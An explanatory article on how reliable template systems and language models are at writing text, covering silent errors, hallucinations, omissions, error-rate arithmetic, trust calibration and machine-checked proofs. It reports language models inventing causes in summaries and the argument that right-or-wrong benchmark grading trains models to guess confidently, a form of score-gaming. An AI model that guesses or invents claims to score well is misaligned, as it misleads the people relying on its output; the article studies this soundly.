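# AI reliability on structured and open-ended tasks, and how people calibrate their trust

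## Structured tasks, open-ended tasks and silent errors

The reliability of software that writes text or code is how often its output is right, which depends on the software and the task. A template system chooses prewritten sentences by rule and fills their gaps with data. Publishers have used such systems for years to write financial, sports and weather news. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, composes text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. It can summarise a meeting, draft a doctor's note or repair a program from a loosely worded request. Both kinds of software can produce well-written text that is wrong. Researchers in computing, medicine, journalism and psychology have studied how often that happens, how many of the mistakes human checkers find, and whether people's trust in each system matches its record.

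### An earnings table and an earnings call

Take an invented company, Tarnbeck Pumps, which has just published these figures for its third quarter.

| Field | This quarter | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit | £6.3 million | £7.0 million a year earlier |
| Earnings per share | 42 pence | 45 pence forecast by analysts |
| Revenue | £84 million | £80 million a year earlier |

A template system turns the table into three sentences by three rules.

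1. If net profit is above zero, use the sentence with "profit" in it; otherwise use the one with "loss". Work out the percentage change on the year and write "up" or "down" to match its sign. Output: "Tarnbeck Pumps reported a third-quarter profit of £6.3 million, down 10% from a year earlier."
2. Compare earnings per share with the forecast. Write "beat" if they are higher, "matched" if equal, "missed" if lower. Output: "Earnings of 42 pence per share missed the 45 pence that analysts had forecast."
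3. Work out the percentage change in revenue and write "rose" or "fell". Output: "Revenue rose 5% to £84 million."

The Associated Press began producing company earnings stories on this pattern in 2014, according to the journalism magazine Nieman Reports. Producing prose from tables, records or other structured data is called data-to-text generation, and templates are its simplest method. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) says templates give full control over the quality of the output. They require a lot of manual work and are poorly suited to writing that has to vary.

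Every word in the three sentences can be traced to a cell or a rule, but the sentences can still be wrong. If a clerk types 48 for 84, the third sentence becomes "Revenue fell 40% to £48 million", which is fluent but false, though anyone who doubts it only has to check one cell.

Later that day Tarnbeck's managers discuss the results with analysts on an earnings call. The finance chief says that profit fell because steel cost more. Ten minutes on, in answer to a question, she mentions that the Leeds plant closed for two weeks of planned maintenance and made up the lost output before the quarter ended. She expects profit to recover next year if steel prices ease. An analyst asks a language model for a short summary and gets this:

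"Profit fell 10% to £6.3 million, which management blamed on higher steel prices and a two-week closure of the Leeds plant. Management expects profit to recover next year if steel prices ease."

The finance chief never blamed the closure, but the plant did close for two weeks and the figures are correct, so a program that compared every name and number in the summary with the transcript would miss the error. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of error in summaries of financial text and calls this one "causal fabrication". The study uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to judge each summary twice against its source, and counts a fault if either judgement reports one. This method may well catch the Leeds error, but it still relies on one fallible model to check another, and no fixed rule could replace it.

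### Three properties of a task

The two jobs differ in their inputs, in how constrained their outputs are, and in whether a machine can check the result. The template receives six numbers in named fields and can produce only a small set of sentences. The language model receives an hour of talk, and thousands of different summaries would be acceptable. A few lines of code can recompute 5% from 84 and 80, but a reader has to judge whether the finance chief blamed the closure.

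Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed as the first mark of a well structured problem a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying the test. Simon also thought that the boundary between well and ill structured problems was "vague, fluid", and that most problems become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver. Before the Tarnbeck template could run, for example, a person had to decide that last year's quarter was the right comparison and that a shortfall of any size counts as "missed".

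A structured task has defined fields as inputs and a correct output that a rule can check against those fields. An open-ended task has many acceptable outputs, and someone must judge what to include, what it means and whether it is right. Specialists in text generation often draw the line differently, according to where the content comes from. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) groups summarisation with translation and data-to-text generation as "directed" tasks, because the source limits the output, and keeps "open-ended" for tasks such as continuing a story. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) sorts them in much the same way. For the person checking it, however, a summary is open-ended, because someone has to decide which parts of the source mattered.

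Many real tasks have some of these properties and lack others. A sports report written from a box score, the table of what each player did in a game, has fixed inputs and numbers that a program can check. But the table doesn't record the game's turning point, and two good reporters might lead with different players. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, chose whole documents written from data records as a harder test than the short descriptions neural systems could already produce. Fixed inputs can also be wrong. According to the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, coaches often enter the statistics for lower-division US college games, and nobody verifies them strictly.

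A hospital discharge summary has a structured format, with headings for diagnosis, medication and follow-up, but its content comes from both laboratory values and free-text notes. Software can compare a dose with the medication list, but a clinician has to decide whether a remark about dizziness from four days ago belongs in the summary. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of machine-written discharge instructions, gives no error frequencies because the researchers found the errors too difficult to label reliably. Ambient scribes, which draft clinical notes from the audio of medical consultations, work from even less structured inputs.

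Bug fixes show nearly the reverse pattern. The request may be a single paragraph from an irritated user, and many different patches could fix the bug. Yet an automated grader, a program that scores output by fixed checks such as software tests, can score the result in seconds. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, judges code by whether it behaves as its specification requires, however it is written. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that someone has to write good tests first, which moves the tedious work of checking code by reading it to an earlier stage.

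Tests don't settle what the request meant, either. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to designing test problems for AI systems, lists "verifiable" and "well-specified" as separate requirements. By its rough standard, a problem is well-specified if two experts' checking programs, each written from the description alone, would accept the same solutions. Many bug reports would not meet this standard. A grader attached to such a report still passes or fails each solution, even where the report leaves the correct behavior unclear.

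| Task | Inputs in fixed fields | Output constrained | Correctness checkable by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings story from a template | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the table |
| Sports report from a box score | Yes | Loosely | Numbers yes, emphasis no |
| Discharge summary | Partly | In form | A few items, such as doses |
| Bug fix with tests | No | No | As far as the tests reach |
| Summary of an earnings call | No | In length | Names and numbers only |

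### Silent errors, hallucinations and omissions

The invented cause in the Tarnbeck summary is a silent error, a mistake in fluent output that triggers no crash, warning or failed check. A crash stops the program and leaves no output to misread. When a model refuses a request, the user knows the work isn't done. A visible formatting fault, such as "Revenue rose [blank]% to £84 million", is obvious to anyone who reads the line. All of these waste time, but the user can see where to look. To find a silent error, someone has to compare the output with its source even though nothing has signalled a problem.

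Whether an error is silent depends partly on the checks around the system. The clerk's 48 passes unnoticed through the current template, but a rule that held back any story with a revenue change above 30% would catch the error. No comparably simple rule would catch the Leeds sentence.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents of silent failure over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system built on language models, which Wu operates. In one, a logging bug stored a web server's error page where the day's material should have been. The model wrote an industry analysis about a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. All 4,286 of the system's automated tests passed. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, after delays of 13 hours to 60 days. Wu collected only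 incidents with a silent phase, and from a single system, so the figures describe how such failures come to light but don't measure how common they are compared with ordinary crashes.

A hallucination is a statement in the output that its source does not support. In summaries by capable models, hallucinations usually come from mishandling the source, rather than from invention as the word suggests. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced 83% of the stronger models' hallucinations in summaries to mishandling of the source text and 17% to outside facts. The Leeds sentence is the more common kind, since everything in it except the causal link came from the call.

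An omission is something important in the source that the output leaves out. If the Tarnbeck summary had promised a recovery next year but dropped "if steel prices ease", every remaining word would have had some basis in the call, but the summary would still have misled the reader. The categories overlap here, because *From Tokens to Semantics* counts a lost qualifier as a hallucination. Without the qualifier, the summary makes a claim that the finance chief didn't make. Omissions are hard to count because someone has to judge what is important. The study of discharge instructions counted only missing clinical information that was necessary for safe and effective care.

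In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this sort of loss can change a decision. They had language models read the transcript of a company's earnings call and decide whether the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish, then decide again from a machine-written summary. The decision changed for 24.9% of calls, compared with 5.7% when the models reread the full transcript. For the management-discussion sections of quarterly filings, the figures were 31.5% and 7.0%, and part of the reason was missing context. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back, 37% of the changed decisions returned to the original, compared with 16 to 19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. The decision-makers were all models,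 so we can only guess how much the summaries would have changed human investors' decisions. Still, the summaries were fluent and factually plausible, and a checker who looked only for false statements would have missed much of the distortion.

### Error rates per sentence, per document and per task

Published error rates for systems like these vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ran from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies tested different systems on different records, and they may also have counted different things. A per-sentence rate is the share of sentences with an error, a per-document rate is the share of documents with at least one, and a per-task rate is the share of tasks that failed. A per-sentence count can miss omissions entirely, because an omission doesn't appear in any sentence.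 The effect of a single error also depends on the task, since one wrong line may make a bug fix useless while a summary with one wrong date may still be useful.

Under one assumption the first rate converts into the second. Let p be the chance that a sentence contains an error, and n the number of sentences. Each sentence is clean with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, so that one sentence's error makes the next no more or less likely, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

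1 − (1 − p)^n

If errors are independent, a system that gets 99% of sentences right would put at least one error in about 26% of 30-sentence documents (1 − 0.99^30) and 63% of 100-sentence documents. To keep the share below 5% for 30-sentence documents, the error rate per sentence would have to fall to about 0.17%.

Real errors tend to cluster. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) put questions about a set of documents to three commercial tools and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. The sample is small, but the faulty responses usually contained several, with an average of four for Google's Gemini, three for its NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. Clustering lowers the share of documents that contain an error. A 1% sentence error rate means an average of 0.3 errors per 30-sentence document, so if each faulty document has three errors, only 10% of documents are faulty. That share could be as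 low as 1%, if every sentence in the faulty documents is wrong, or as high as 30%, if no document has more than one error. Assuming that errors are independent gives 26%, near the top of that range. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats the formula as an "intuition pump" for a similar reason, which is that a model that misreads one constraint early tends to get everything that depends on it wrong.

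Arguments about long tasks often use the same arithmetic, with steps in place of sentences, and it can mislead there too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) first assumes that each step has the same, independent chance of being right. A model that gets 99% of steps right would then have a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps, and one at 99.5% would have a 50% chance of finishing 138. The paper then shows that real models' step accuracy isn't constant and that they can correct their own mistakes. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of dependent calls to software services, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments when tested on them individually. If the segments were independent, it would complete 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from correlation, since a model that can handle the early segments of a chain can usually handle the later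 ones, and some comes from the grading, since a run through the whole chain doesn't have to pass every intermediate check again.

### Trust calibration

Editors and doctors rarely see any of these rates, but they still have to decide how closely to check a system's output. Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is on a given task. The idea comes from research on autopilots and industrial controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) says that both attitude and reliance should match the system's capability under the conditions users actually face.

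Average accuracy makes it harder to calibrate trust in a product that does several kinds of task. Suppose a newsroom gets 1,000 items a month from one product: 900 template stories, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, and 100 summaries of earnings calls, of which one in ten is wrong. The product is right 98.9% of the time. An editor who trusts everything at that level will trust the template stories slightly too little and the summaries far too much. The editor needs to know the product's local reliability, meaning how often it is right on the particular kind of task at hand. Lee and See say a person's trust has functional specificity when it attaches to separate functions of a system and can differ between them. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies both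 terms to coding tools.

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of a system's errors that the reviewer finds before anyone uses the output. If the editor checks all 100 summaries against their transcripts and finds six of the ten errors, the catch rate is 60% and four faulty summaries go out. About one of the 900 template stories, which nobody checks, also goes out with an error.

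## Theory: why reliability differs between the two kinds of task

### Repeated and scattered errors

A template system goes wrong when its data are wrong, when one of its rules is wrong, or when it meets a case nobody foresaw. The first rule in Tarnbeck's template, which covers net profit, fails in an unforeseen case, when a loss is followed by a profit. If a company lost £2.1 million last year and made £6.3 million this year, the template divides the change of £8.4 million by −£2.1 million, gets −400%, and reports a profit "down 400% from a year earlier".

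It will write the same nonsense for every company that has moved from a loss to a profit. An editor who spots one such story can find the others by checking which companies lost money last year, and can fix them all with one new rule. Errors in the data can also repeat. If nobody corrects the clerk's 48, next year's story will be wrong too, because it will compare the new revenue with £48 million. Correcting that one cell fixes both stories. But the clerk's slips follow no pattern, so finding one doesn't help the editor find the next.

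A language model's errors are scattered in the same way. The editor can cut the invented cause from the Tarnbeck summary, but there is no faulty rule to fix, and the next summary may contain a different invention or none. Even repeating the same request can produce a new error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, although the prompt told the model to answer only if it knew.

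Whether errors share a cause matters to anyone who checks by sampling. Suppose 100 documents in 10,000 are faulty and a reviewer reads 300 at random. If one bad rule caused all 100 faults, the reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and fixing the rule corrects them all. If the faults are unrelated, the reviewer will find about three and leave about 97. But a bad rule can spoil thousands of documents before anyone notices it.

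Language models' errors follow only loose patterns. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. A user who knows that a model miscounts letters can avoid asking it to count them, but still can't tell which sentence of a summary is wrong.

### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce false statements.

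Their result about pretraining links writing to an easier job, which is to look at a finished piece of text and say whether it is valid. Picture a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. If there are E possible errors, count the model as accepting a text when its probability is above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

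error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's own writing scores above 1/E and how often the training text does.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half the test. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/E and there are E/10 of them, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes, but they add only 5 points to the test's error rate. Valid texts that the model wrongly rejects count double for a similar reason. If δ is small, texts to which the model gives a probability of 1/E or less make up about the same share of its writing as of the training text. At most V of these texts are valid, so valid texts can account for at most V/E of the model's writing, and the rest of that share must be errors.

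Both corrections are often small. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. So a pretrained model that can't tell valid text from invalid will write errors even if every document it learned from was correct.

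Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, the paper borrows a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well be right about the facts it saw once, which serve only to estimate the share it never saw. The full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this minimum, where N is the number of training examples. That lowers the 20% by nearly 12 percentage points when N is a million and by half a point when N is a billion.

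Other errors occur because a model is too weak for the task. A program that uses only the two previous words can't determine whether "completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time if the two are equally common. The letter-counting mistake is also this kind of error. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. Better models make fewer of these errors, but a model can avoid errors about patternless facts only by learning the facts, looking them up or declining to answer.

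A template takes its facts from a table, so it doesn't have to remember any. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar system, a database of fixed questions and answers with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can do very little, but it never hallucinates, and they use it to rebut the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A real template is a little less safe, because it replies "I don't know" only where somebody has written a rule for that, and nobody had written one for the company that moved from loss to profit.

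The birthday theorem explains less about errors in summaries, where the model is given the source. *HALoGEN* traced most of the stronger models' hallucinations in summaries to mishandling of that source, which rare facts can't explain. The weak-model explanation fits better, but it doesn't predict how often a good model will misreport a plant closure as a cause of lower profit.

Kalai and colleagues then argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how developers grade models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Under this grading, a guess scores higher on average than a blank answer, however unlikely the guess is to be right, so developers who tune a model for high scores also train it to guess.

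They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

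| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score for answering, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

This part of the paper is an argument from incentives. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less.

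One criticism of the theory concerns its definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The earlier version also left out prompts. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" responses, and allows any set of plausible texts to be defined as the errors. It still assumes that all the training text is valid. Kalai and colleagues defend this assumption as cautious, since mistakes in the training data would probably raise error rates.

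Another objection is that a model with a search engine doesn't need to remember facts such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but reply that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing, and that search may not help with errors such as miscounting letters.

The theory has a more basic limit for open-ended tasks. The paper acknowledges that it counts a biography as one error whether it contains one false statement or ten, and that it can't handle a user who asks about phones and means landlines. More generally, the proof assumes that all possible texts have already been sorted into valid and invalid. To apply it to the Tarnbeck summary, someone would first have to decide whether a version without "if steel prices ease" is valid, and that judgement is what makes the task open-ended. Abstaining is also harder to define,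 because an editor who asked for a summary has little use for "I don't know" and would rather have a doubtful sentence marked or left out.

### Gans's model of uneven reliability

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, University of Toronto economist Gans (2026) calls a system "jagged" when it is excellent at one task and confidently wrong at another that looks much the same. The paper starts from the perspective of the user, who cares about how reliable the system is on the task at hand but usually sees only its average reliability across tasks.

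In the model, tasks lie along a line with similar tasks close together, and each has a number as its correct answer. The answers drift at random from one task to the next, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. At scattered "knowledge points" the AI knows the answer exactly. Between two of them it interpolates, which means drawing a straight line between the known answers and reading off a value. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

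d(X − d)/X

This is zero at either end and X/4 in the middle, and it averages X/6 over the gap.

Long gaps are therefore worse, and users encounter them more often than a count of the gaps would suggest. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres would wrongly decide to cross based on the engineer's average of 5 metres.

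The size of the effect depends on how uneven the spans are. If CV is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean, the walker's average is the mean multiplied by (1 + CV²). Here the standard deviation is 3 and the mean is 5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. Gans assumes that knowledge points fall at random with density λ. The average gap is 1/λ and CV is 1, so the gap containing a task averages 2/λ. Dividing this by 6 gives an expected squared error of 1/(3λ).

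Let q be the largest squared error at which using the AI is still worthwhile. It is high where mistakes are cheap or easy to check. A blind user, who can't see which tasks are risky and must use the AI for all of them or none, should adopt it only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

A benchmark with one question from each gap would estimate the error at 1/(6λ), half the true figure. With an average gap of 5, the real threshold for adoption is 1.67, but the benchmark would put it at 0.83. A user with a q of 1.2 would therefore adopt the AI because of the benchmark and be worse off. A user who could see the local error would use the AI only where that error was below q, and would gain something even from a system too unreliable to adopt without that knowledge. In the model, this knowledge becomes less valuable as the system improves.

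Gans treats scaling, meaning more data and computing power, as a rise in λ. Doubling the number of pylons evenly halves the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker is safer everywhere but still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. Average scores can therefore keep rising while users still encounter surprising failures. A developer who aims new training data at the weakest areas does better than one who adds it at random, just as an extra pylon helps the walker most when it divides a long span.

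| Bridge | Average span | Average span underfoot |
|---|---|---|
| Spans of 2 and 8 metres | 5.0 m | 6.8 m |
| Twice as many pylons (1 and 4) | 2.5 m | 3.4 m |
| One extra pylon in each long span (2, 4 and 4) | 3.3 m | 3.6 m |
| One extra pylon in each short span (1, 1 and 8) | 3.3 m | 6.6 m |

The bottom two bridges have the same average span, so they would score the same on a benchmark that weights every span equally. A developer who wants a better score on that benchmark has no reason to start with the long spans.

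The model is highly simplified. Real tasks don't lie on a line, most answers aren't numbers, and no language model is an ideal interpolator. Gans notes that the inspection paradox also holds in more dimensions, although the simple formulas don't. The model comes close to assuming that unevenness persists, because scaling in its basic version adds points at random and so keeps the same mixture of long and short gaps. It also implies that adding knowledge never makes any task worse, which isn't guaranteed for real updates.

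The most important assumption is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. People may ask mostly about things that many others have written about, and Kalai and colleagues observe that models seldom err on such facts, Einstein's birthday for example. If 80% of the walker's steps fell on the short spans, the average span underfoot would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, shorter than the engineer's 5. So whether a benchmark overstates or understates a system's reliability depends on what its users ask, and a newsroom or hospital would have to sample its own requests to find out. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the gaps of any real system.

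In these terms, people use a template system only at its knowledge points. A template for earnings stories can't be used on an earnings call, which protects its users from the long spans. The template accepted the company that went from loss to profit because its data arrived in the same fields as every other company's.

### Machine-checked proofs as a test case

Kalai and Gans both explain where errors come from. A rival view is that reliability depends less on how open-ended a task is than on whether anyone can check the result by rule. Earnings stories can't settle this, because they are both tightly limited and easy to check. Mathematical proofs can help, because a theorem may have many proofs and finding one takes invention, yet a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

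A checker can make an unreliable model's output reliable. Suppose a model writes a valid proof in 30% of its attempts. Without a checker, 70% of the proofs it returns are wrong. With a checker, it can try ten times and return only a proof that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will be valid 97% of the time, and otherwise the user gets no proof rather than a wrong one. If a model writes ten summaries of an earnings call and there is no checker, an editor has to read all ten to find a good one.

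On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover only the roughly 9% that it solved or made progress on. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release included Lean versions of many of the proofs.

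OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that none of the three had a Lean proof and that about 45% of the 722 papers had some Lean code.

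That is what the rival view predicts, but the withdrawals alone are weak evidence for it. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code. If the three withdrawn papers had contained independent errors, the chance that all three would lack Lean code by luck would have been about 17% (0.55³). But they shared a single error, so the chance was 55%. Three withdrawals in 722 papers also don't give an error rate, because they reflect only what somebody found within a day. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them with repairs to proofs, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

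The way Lean works is the better evidence. If a sign error breaks a step of a formal proof, the proof won't compile, so the author finds out before publication. The same mistake in an ordinary manuscript is a silent error. This particular error also spread to two later papers, as a bad template rule would, and OpenAI could trace it because those papers openly relied on the first.

The reverse case, a task with very few possible outputs and no way to check them, also favours the rival view. Lee and colleagues asked models for a company's outlook and allowed only three answers. This limit prevented badly written answers, but the models could still give wrong ones. Some answers changed when the models reread the same transcript, and no rule could determine which was right.

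How open-ended a task is affects how many errors a system makes, and checking determines how many of those errors reach the reader. A template that makes one error in 1,000 stories is reliable without a checker, but a model that writes mostly invalid proofs is reliable only if a checker rejects them.

Checking also has to be fast enough to be practical, and proofs that could be checked only in principle a few years ago can now be checked overnight. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates how long it would have taken to formalise by hand OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A rule of thumb for undergraduate textbooks is 40 hours a page. If a research paper takes 20 times the effort, the total is 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and hours on a computer aren't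 the same as hours of a mathematician's time, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the guess or the comparison were far off.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles, but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile. A slip that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous, since its proof would pass. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean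 code" would be wrong to assume that the main theorem had been machine-checked.

An expert can usually compare a statement with a paper quickly, and much faster than reading the proof, but it can be a big job. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general family. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Lean accepted the proof.

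## Controlled tests of systems that turn data into text

A newsroom that uses templates to write from tables and a language model to write about earnings calls can't tell whether the templates make fewer mistakes because they are the better method or because tables are easier to write from. A controlled test gives both systems the same data. If the difference comes from the task, a language model should be nearly as accurate as a template when it writes from a table.

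### Counting errors by hand

The simplest tests use facts that each consist of a subject, a property and a value. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2024) gives the example of (Mozart, birthplace, Vienna) and (Mozart, birth year, 1756), which a system could write up as "Mozart was born in 1756 in Vienna." The text has to state every fact and add nothing, so this is about as structured as a writing task gets.

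If the data give the wrong birthplace for Mozart, who was born in Salzburg, a sentence that repeats it matches the data but is false. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, would count this as an error because they think users want to know what is true. They record no error if a system has no data on a team's next opponent, invents one and happens to be right. Warczyński and colleagues compare the text with the data alone, so they would accept the Mozart sentence and count the invented opponent as an error.

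Thomson and Reiter studied basketball reports that neural systems had written from box scores. In their method, three people read each report, underline every mistake, name its type and write in the correction, and the researchers keep the mistakes that a majority marked. In a sample report that illustrates the method, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" follows a sentence about the Memphis Grizzlies' leading scorer. The number is correct, but the context implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when he played for the Phoenix Suns.

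The readers found 418 errors in 21 real reports, or about one every 15 words. The most common errors were wrong numbers (184) and wrong names (105). According to *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020), even the best report had seven errors. Those systems date from 2017 to 2020, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the marking method.

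Recent studies tend to sort errors by how the text relates to the data. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) uses four categories and illustrates them with a short text about a television actor.

- Incorrect: the text gives the actor's birth year as 1991, and the data give 1981.
- Not checkable: the text calls the actor "popular", and the data don't mention popularity.
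- Misleading: the text says "used to be" an actor, which suggests that the actor has died.
- Other: the text adds a pointless note about where the data came from.

Underlining can't record omissions, so researchers have to ask separately whether anything is missing.

### Rules written by language models

Writing templates by hand for a large collection of facts is slow, so Warczyński and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, write rules instead. They used WebNLG, a benchmark of facts from 16 subject areas with matching texts written by people. For each training example that the existing rules didn't cover, they gave Llama the facts and the human text, and it wrote a few lines of Python to turn the facts into the text. They kept a rule if its output was within five single-character edits of the human text. Otherwise Llama tried to correct it, and after two failed corrections it started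 over once. This produced 3,408 rules, and Llama wrote about 110,000 more from examples it had made up. The finished system runs without a language model.

In a follow-up, *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) replaced this large set of rules with 16 programs, one per subject area, averaging 168 lines each. Several copies of a model shared the work. One wrote at least three test cases for every property, one designed the program and another wrote the code. Llama 3.3 judged whether each output was right, and an analyst sent faulty functions back for rewriting or requested a new design. The cycle ended when the program passed every test or the limit on attempts was reached.

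Both studies compared the rules with two models. One was a prompted model, which received only the facts and instructions to write them up. The other was BART, an older and much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on WebNLG. Specialists then checked the texts. A major hallucination is a claim that the data don't support, and a minor one is a slip such as a misspelled name.

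| System | Texts checked | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by Llama 3 | 75 | 13% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 75 | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| BART, fine-tuned | 75 | 33% | 20% | 19% |
| Programs written by GPT-4.1 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 100 | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| BART, fine-tuned | 100 | 40% | 22% | 25% |

In the top two rows, the rules written by Llama 3 put an unsupported fact into 10 of 75 texts, while Llama 3 did so in five when it wrote the texts itself. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the view that a system is accurate simply because it uses rules.

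Warczyński and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated, because Llama based most of its rules on texts it had written itself, which could contain hallucinations, and could then make further mistakes in the code. They add that Llama may have seen WebNLG's test data in training, which would inflate its results when it wrote text directly. The check on each rule was also weak. The instructions called for code that would work with other names, but the check used only the example that had prompted the rule. A rule that always printed "Vienna" would reproduce the Mozart sentence perfectly, but it would also print "Vienna" for every other composer.

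GPT-4.1's programs did much better, with no hallucinations in 100 texts. But the sample is small, and a system that hallucinated in 3% of its texts would still produce 100 without hallucinations about 5% of the time. The programs also omitted facts as often as the prompted model did.

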